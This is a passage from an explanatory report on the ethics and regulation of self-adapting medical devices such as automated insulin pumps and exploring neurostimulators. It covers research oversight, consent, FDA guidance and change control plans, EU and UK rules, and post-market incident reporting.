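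What an algorithm learns from one patient is often used beyond that patient's care, because developers usually keep the data to improve the next version. Even if they deleted the data, the first uses of a new algorithm would test whether it is safe, and the answer matters to every later patient. The same activity can therefore be treatment and research at once, since the algorithm searches for this patient's best setting while its developers find out whether the algorithm works. The Belmont Report's general rule is that any activity with an element of research should be reviewed. The report also recommends formally studying radically new procedures at an early stage. The teams that tested safe optimisation on spinal stimulation treated their work as research, with ethics approval and supervision by therapists.

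In the US, the argument also fails because the FDA's device rules apply whether or not a study seeks generalizable knowledge. They cover research on one or more people to determine whether a device is safe or effective, so a study of a single patient can need an investigational device exemption (IDE). Doctors have wide freedom in how they use legally marketed devices, but that freedom does not cover an unauthorised algorithm.

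The argument is much stronger for an algorithm that the FDA has authorised. A patient whose Omnipod 5 revises its estimate of insulin need is receiving treatment, because earlier studies tested the adaptation rule and the pump is using it as intended. If the manufacturer randomly assigned users to two versions of the rule to see which worked better, those users would be in a study, even if both versions were good.

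Kass, Faden and colleagues argued in 2013 that the distinction between research and treatment is a poor guide to which activities need ethical oversight, because ordinary care can also expose patients to unproven interventions and avoidable risks. For self-tuning devices, their argument suggests that the amount of oversight should depend on how dangerous the settings the algorithm can reach are, and on how well anyone understands its behaviour. It gives no reason to exempt an algorithm from review, and it might justify more scrutiny of how clinicians tune devices by hand.

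### Consent to settings nobody has chosen yet

US rules require researchers to tell participants that they are joining research, which procedures are experimental, what the foreseeable risks are and what other treatments exist. Where relevant, the consent form must also say that the treatment may carry unforeseeable risks. When an algorithm explores, researchers cannot list in advance the settings a participant will receive, because they depend on how that participant responds.

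Participants can consent to the range of settings an algorithm may try, the method it uses to choose among them and the worst effects that researchers expect anywhere in that range. Researchers can't describe every setting individually, because a stimulator with 16 contacts has far too many. People who join a randomised trial also consent without knowing which treatment they will receive, although in that case the researchers can describe both treatments beforehand.

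A useful explanation might tell the patient: "The device will try about 20 settings over three months. Some will probably feel worse than your present one, because the device tests them partly to learn about you. You can return to your usual setting at any time by pressing this button." A patient would learn more from this than from a technical description of the algorithm. It also addresses the therapeutic misconception, which Appelbaum, Roth and Lidz named in 1982. Research participants often assume that every decision about their treatment is made for their own benefit.

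The E20 draft recommends that consent forms cover possible adaptive changes and that participants understand that these changes reflect improved knowledge about the treatment. That explanation fits a planned analysis that drops an inferior dose, but it would mislead someone whose stimulator has just moved to a new setting because the algorithm has little data on that setting.

When researchers describe the risks to patients, they should not quote SafeOpt's theoretical guarantee if the program they run lacks it. Reporting the results from earlier patients is more honest. If none of the first ten had an unacceptable effect, researchers can say so, but they should add that the true share of patients affected could still be as high as about 26%.

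Consent given on the first day cannot cover everything learned as the algorithm explores. When appropriate, the consent form must say that participants will be told of significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. The protocol can also require a new conversation with the participant before the algorithm enters a new part of its range, such as above 2.5 milliamps. This is particularly important if stimulation can alter mood, because a hypomanic patient may agree to an increase that they would have refused before the study.

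Participants may withdraw at any time, but those with an implant cannot simply return the device. Before the operation, they need to know which settings the stimulator will return to, whether the algorithm can be switched off without losing ordinary stimulation, and who will pay for replacement batteries and follow-up after the study ends.

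## What is required before an adaptive device may be sold and changed

A study usually ends within a few years, but a device on sale may treat patients for longer, and its maker will probably want to change the software in that time. In the United States, the maker needs the FDA's authorisation to sell a closed-loop device. Implanted stimulators need premarket approval, for which the maker must show that the device is safe and effective. Insulin controllers such as Control-IQ and the Omnipod 5 need only 510(k) clearance, for which the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

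### The FDA's advice on closed-loop devices

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, which lists the delivery limits described earlier, also advises makers on what to analyse, build and test. It divides hazards into three groups:

- **Patient.** People respond differently to the same dose, their response changes over time, and other treatments interfere with it.
- **Device.** A sensor drifts, a pump reaches its maximum rate or two components lose contact.
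- **User.** Clinicians who leave the work to the device may trust it too much, lose track of the patient's condition or forget how to do the job themselves.

Manufacturers helped write this list. GE asked the FDA to add sensor drift and Medtronic asked it to add sensor failure, according to *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023).

A closed-loop device can also hide a patient's decline by compensating for it. Suppose a patient is bleeding after surgery while a device controls blood pressure. The device gives more and more vasopressor, so the pressure stays normal and the monitor's low-pressure alarm never sounds. The rising dose is the only sign of trouble, so the FDA advises makers to show users the current and past doses, with an alarm if necessary.

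The guidance also covers entrance criteria, the information the device needs before it may begin automatic treatment, and exit criteria, the information it gives the user when it stops. If a fault ends automatic treatment, the device enters its fallback mode. In the FDA's example, a drug pump that loses its sensor continues at a preset rate and shows the user why it switched, how much drug it has given and how to fix the problem. Before automatic treatment resumes, the device prompts the user to enter any doses they gave in the meantime, because an unrecorded dose could take the total over the limit.

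The Omnipod 5 has a fallback of this kind. According to an FDA file reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, the pump gives no more than the preset background insulin after 20 minutes without sensor data.

The FDA also recommends logging the device's variables, mode changes and user actions, so that an investigator can find the cause of an injury. If the device adapts, the log also needs to include what it had learned by the time of the injury, because otherwise nobody can work out why it gave a particular dose.

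For much of the engineering detail, the guidance refers makers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop controllers. The standard describes a controller's performance by how it responds to a change. Suppose a device has to raise blood pressure from 55 to 65. The pressure might first reach 65 after three minutes (the response time), peak at 69 (an overshoot of 4) and settle after eight minutes (the settling time) at 66 (a steady-state deviation of 1). The maker specifies acceptable values for these measures and tests whether the device meets them.

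### Testing the worst case

Makers should test the device under the worst conditions they can reasonably foresee, including unusual patients, noisy sensors and every combination of adjustable settings. For example, five settings with four values each give 1,024 combinations, and testing each combination on ten simulated patients under five kinds of disturbance takes 51,200 runs. At two seconds a run, a computer can finish in just over a day, but no animal or human study could cover so many cases.

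As with the simulated diabetes patients described earlier, the reliability of a simulated test depends on how accurate the model of the patient is. According to the guidance, makers generally design the controller with one model and test it with a different, often more detailed one. They can also connect the real pump or stimulator to a simulated patient, which reveals delays and mechanical limits that a fully simulated test leaves out. Animal studies are for questions that calculation, bench tests and clinical studies cannot answer.

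A controller that copies a clinical guideline needs testing too. The FDA gives the example of a trial in which staff adjusted an infusion once an hour using a fixed table. A device could apply the same table every minute. If the rule is to raise the rate by one step whenever blood pressure is low, the device could take 60 steps in the time that staff took one, before the drug had taken full effect.

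If the instructions rely on the user to notice a dangerous situation and step in, the maker should show that users do so. The FDA suggests letting trainees experience automation failures, including missing alarms, in practice sessions.

### Where the advice stops

The guidance is not binding, so a maker may use another approach that satisfies the law. It gives no specific recommendations on clinical studies. *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* (Lenz, 2022) noted that clinical testing was not a major focus of the draft version. The guidance also says that implants such as neurostimulators may raise further questions, for example about long-term use, but it does not answer them.

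The FDA asks makers of devices that use machine learning to describe the model, the training and the patients who supplied the data, and to consult the agency about anything else. It recommends worst-case tests on the "final finished device", but a device that keeps adapting has no final dosing rule. A maker can deal with this by testing the most extreme states the device could reach by learning, such as the highest and lowest estimates of a patient's insulin need that the software allows.

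### Binding rules for insulin controllers

Insulin controllers have their own legally binding rules. Tandem applied for authorisation of Control-IQ in July 2019, and the FDA granted it that December. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added the conditions of that authorisation to federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356. Makers of similar controllers can now use the 510(k) route if they meet these conditions, which US law calls special controls.

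| | Closed-loop guidance (advice) | Insulin controller rule (binding) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical evidence | No specific advice on study design | Data from the intended patients, and for each type of insulin unless the maker can justify leaving one out |
| Lost communication | Design a safe fallback mode | Show by testing that treatment stays safe during and after the interruption |
| Log | Record variables, mode changes and user actions | Store commands, faults, alarms and lost connections |
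| Sensors and pumps | Check that they are good enough for closed-loop use | Use only cleared types, unless the FDA accepts an alternative |
| After sale | Watch for changes to other companies' components | Agree who handles complaints and incident reports, and collect more data if the FDA finds it necessary |

The maker must also publish how often severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis occurred in its study and warn against use in children except where evidence supports it.

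The FDA's rule sets no numerical limit on the dose and does not mention learning. Many of its conditions require whatever is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", so their strictness depends on the reviewers. The agency cleared the latest Omnipod 5 algorithm under the same regulation as Control-IQ, although the Omnipod 5 adapts more (FDA, 2025). When it authorised the first controller, it warned that wrong calculations and delayed insulin "can still occur" (quoted in MobiHealthNews).

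### Adapting a rule and rewriting it

A device that adapts can be described by two equations:

dose = *π*(measurements, *θ*)

new *θ* = *U*(old *θ*, the patient's data), kept within a range *Θ*.

Here *π* is the dosing rule, *θ* is what the device has learned about the patient, such as daily insulin need, and *U* is the method for updating *θ*. The FDA authorises *π*, *U* and *Θ* together. The device may then change the dose and *θ* any number of times, but the maker may not freely change *π*, *U* or *Θ*.

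| Event | What changes | New authorisation? |
|---|---|---|
| The pump gives less insulin tonight | The dose | No |
| The pump raises its estimate of the wearer's daily need | *θ* | No |
| The maker lengthens the glucose forecast from 30 to 60 minutes | *π* | Probably |
| The maker lets the estimate rise twice as high | *Θ* | Probably |

The maker of a cleared device has to submit a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can make smaller repairs without one, after testing and documenting them. Changes to an approved stimulator go through a similar process, using supplementary applications.

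The Omnipod 5 is an authorised device that changes *θ*. Medtronic's adaptive deep brain stimulation system is also authorised, but it adjusts only the stimulation current, and a clinician sets everything else. Neither device chooses a dose in order to learn from it.

As in a study, the boundary between adapting and rewriting gives less protection if *U* is very flexible. Reviewers therefore need evidence about everything *Θ* allows, and a narrow *Θ* is much easier to test.

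### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA took nearly six months, from 10 June to 3 December 2025, to review Insulet's application for the latest Omnipod 5 algorithm. A maker that expects to change its software repeatedly can avoid some of these waits with a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can later carry out the listed changes without a new application. Congress wrote such plans into law in 2022.

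FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers devices that use artificial intelligence. An August 2024 draft would extend these plans to other devices, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The extension matters for pumps and stimulators because many of them follow rules that engineers wrote by hand.

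IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from a forum of national regulators, describes the same three parts. For an insulin controller they might look like this:

- **Description of changes.** The maker will lengthen the glucose forecast from 30 minutes to at most 45.
- **Change plan.** It will test the new version on recorded data from 500 patients, and release it only if predicted time below 70 mg/dL rises by no more than 0.2 percentage points. It will then tell users what has changed.
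- **Impact assessment.** A longer forecast may stop insulin earlier but also cause more false alarms, so the maker explains how it will check for both.

If the new version fails the test, the maker cannot release it under the plan. Every change must also stay within the device's original intended use. IMDRF suggests that this may include retraining a model on newer data so that it works for more of the patients it was already meant for. Extending a pump for type 1 diabetes to people with type 2 would be a new use. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

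Small permitted losses can add up. Suppose a controller keeps patients in range 70% of the time, and the plan accepts any update that is at most 1 percentage point worse than the previous version. After ten updates the figure could fall to 60%, even though every update passed. IMDRF recommends comparing each change with the unchanged device and assessing the combined effect of all changes, which would reveal the total loss.

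A plan also has drawbacks for the maker. The first application takes longer to prepare and is harder to review, and altering the plan later usually requires another authorisation. IMDRF suggests that makers worried about a late launch leave the plan out of the first application and submit it with the first change.

Caption Guidance, software that helps people take ultrasound images of the heart, was an early device with such a plan. The FDA authorised it in 2020. A bad update to it could produce poor images, but a bad update to a device that doses automatically could injure patients before anyone had looked at the result.

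### Automatic updates and updates for one patient

IMDRF says a plan can specify whether software installs a change automatically or a person has to act first. The plan can also specify whether every device gets the same change or the change differs between hospitals or patients. But some countries may not allow changes for a single hospital or patient, and some accept no plans at all.

When software retunes itself for one patient, the change is hard to test because only that patient's data can show whether the new version suits them. The maker can test a general update on data from hundreds of people before releasing it. For a single patient, showing with 95% confidence that a serious problem occurs on fewer than 1% of days would take 299 days without one. Software that retunes every week can't collect that much evidence for any single version.

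The maker can instead test the retuning method on many patients beforehand, then give each new version a simpler check, such as whether its doses stay close to those the patient already tolerates. This in effect moves the change from *π* to *θ*, and the FDA could authorise the change as ordinary adaptation without a plan.

General and individual changes can also interfere with each other. If the maker replaces the forecast in a pump that has spent a year adjusting to one person, the pump's learned estimate may no longer fit. IMDRF asks makers to consider this interaction carefully.

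### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts implanted stimulators in its highest risk class, along with closed-loop systems whose built-in measurements largely determine the treatment. Automated insulin systems are therefore classified more strictly in Europe than in the United States. A private testing organisation, called a notified body, assesses these devices before sale and must approve later changes that could affect safety or performance.

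The AI Act adds some rules for devices that learn. It covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules people have written. A stimulator with a fixed beta threshold probably falls outside it, while one that fits a model to the patient and searches for better settings probably falls inside. For medical devices in the higher risk classes, the Act contains three requirements that matter here:

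- **Changes determined in advance.** If a device keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they need no new assessment under the Act.
- **Feedback loops.** The maker must reduce the risk that biased outputs distort the data the system later learns from. The effect of a falsely high sensor on a pump's estimate of daily insulin, described earlier, is a loop of this kind.
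- **Human oversight.** People must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announcement reports that Parliament approved amendments in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval later that month. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products now take effect on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. They were delayed partly because the technical standards are late. A maker who follows the standards can presume that its system complies, but by October only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared.

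The date may matter less if medical devices are no longer directly subject to the Act's requirements by then. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the device regulation that could have this effect. Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Health ministers were still discussing the reform in September 2026.

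### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, devices fall under regulations from 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. In 2023, the UK regulator and its US and Canadian counterparts published principles for change control plans, but these are not law.

The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) published recommendations in September, including a chapter on regulation over a product's whole lifetime. Patients and the public told the commission that they want human oversight. The recommendations have no legal force until the government acts on them.

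### A stimulator that begins to search at home

Suppose a stimulator already on sale adjusts stimulation in response to beta power, within limits that a clinician sets. Its maker offers a software update that tries a new combination of thresholds and pulse width every two weeks while the patient is at home, and keeps the combination that works best.

The FDA has already approved every one of these settings, but it approved them for a clinician to choose, often with the patient in the room. The update removes that check and adds a method of choosing, *U*, that the device did not have before. This weakens any argument from the maker that nothing important has changed because the settings were already approved.

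| Version of the stimulator | Likely treatment in the US |
|---|---|
| It follows beta power within the clinician's limits | Already authorised |
| It suggests a setting and the clinician decides | New submission, unless an authorised plan describes the change |
| It tries settings by itself at home | New submission with clinical data |
| Once authorised to search, it moves to another permitted setting | No submission |
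| The maker widens the range it may search | New submission, unless an authorised plan describes the change |

A change control plan would be a poor way to introduce the search, even though the change might fit within the intended use because the treatment's purpose stays the same. The maker would have to state a test that the new software must pass. No bench test or computer model can show how a patient will feel after two weeks on an unfamiliar setting, so the maker would first have to study the search in people, under an investigational device exemption. A plan would be more useful later, for instance to shorten the wait between settings once enough patients had used the first version.

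In the EU, the notified body would have to approve the update. Devices already on sale when the AI Act's rules take effect are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, and adding a search would probably count as a significant change. The maker would then have to deal with feedback loops. If the device drops a setting after one bad fortnight and never tries it again, it will not collect the data that could show that flu, rather than the setting, was the cause. Having a clinician read the log at the next visit would also not be enough human oversight. As in a study, the patient needs a way to restore the old setting at once, and the clinic needs an alert when somebody uses it.

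### Too strict or too loose?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mainly provided more time. One complaint from the medical field is that makers must follow both the AI Act and the device regulation. Manis (2026), in *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l’intelligenza artificiale*, notes that the two are structured differently, since the device regulation starts from the purpose the maker declares. Speakers at an industry conference also called for a simpler framework, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

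Delay can harm patients as well as makers. Suppose an update would prevent one severe low per 100 patient-years, and 100,000 people use the pump. Waiting six months for permission means 500 severe lows that the update would have prevented. But if the update contains an error that causes one extra severe low per 100 patient-years, releasing it six months early causes 500 more. The argument for speed therefore depends on how reliably the maker's own tests can distinguish a helpful update from a harmful one. Those tests are more reliable for a new glucose forecast, which the maker can check against recorded data, than for a search that changes how a patient feels.

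TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, takes the opposite view. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it warns against using the device reform as a pretext for removing medical devices from the AI Act. Both sides have a financial interest, since TÜV-Verband's members earn money from testing and manufacturers save money when rules are relaxed.

The US system also has gaps. For an implant that learns, the general closed-loop guidance is voluntary and does not answer the most important questions. The glycaemic rule is stricter, but it covers only one kind of device. The existing rules look adequate for a device that adapts within a narrow, tested range. Two sets of European requirements for such a device are hard to justify if both require the same evidence. The rules are least adequate for devices that explore, because no rule specifies how much discomfort or risk a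 device on sale may impose in order to learn.

### Recalls and incident reports

Makers must report serious harm after sale. In the US they generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused. The EU and Great Britain allow 15 days for most serious incidents.

Some of the best-known faults in automated insulin systems have been outside the dosing algorithm. In 2025, Abbott corrected glucose sensors that read too low. In 2023, Insulet warned that its Omnipod 5 phone app could drop a decimal point at the start of a number, so a user who typed .5 units might get 5. In 2024, Tandem recalled an iPhone app version that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery. The FDA had counted 224 injuries and no deaths by that April. The Tandem case shows that an update can stop a pump without changing the dosing algorithm, so a maker has to test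 the whole system after every change. The FDA advises makers to check the recall history of any marketed sensor or pump they build into a closed-loop system.

These cases do not establish that the algorithms are safer than the parts around them. The effect of a slightly wrong dose is harder to notice than a dead battery, because it looks like normal variation in blood sugar. Suppose a flaw in the algorithm causes one severe low per 1,000 patient-years. The two Control-IQ trials described earlier covered about 80 patient-years, so they would have had about an 8% chance of including at least one. Among 100,000 users, the flaw would cause 100 severe lows a year. But if severe lows already occur at a rate of 2 per 100 patient-years, there would also be 2,000 from other causes, and many of the 2,100 would never be reported to the maker. Device logs can help because investigators can search them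 for the sequence of readings and doses that the flaw produces, instead of counting all severe lows.

A device that explores would be even harder to monitor through incident reports. US rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or perform as intended. If a stimulator tries a permitted setting and the patient feels miserable for two weeks, the device has still performed as intended. Unless the patient is seriously injured, the maker may have nothing to report. To close this gap, regulators could require makers of such devices to publish how often patients stop a trial setting early and how much worse they felt on it than on their usual setting.
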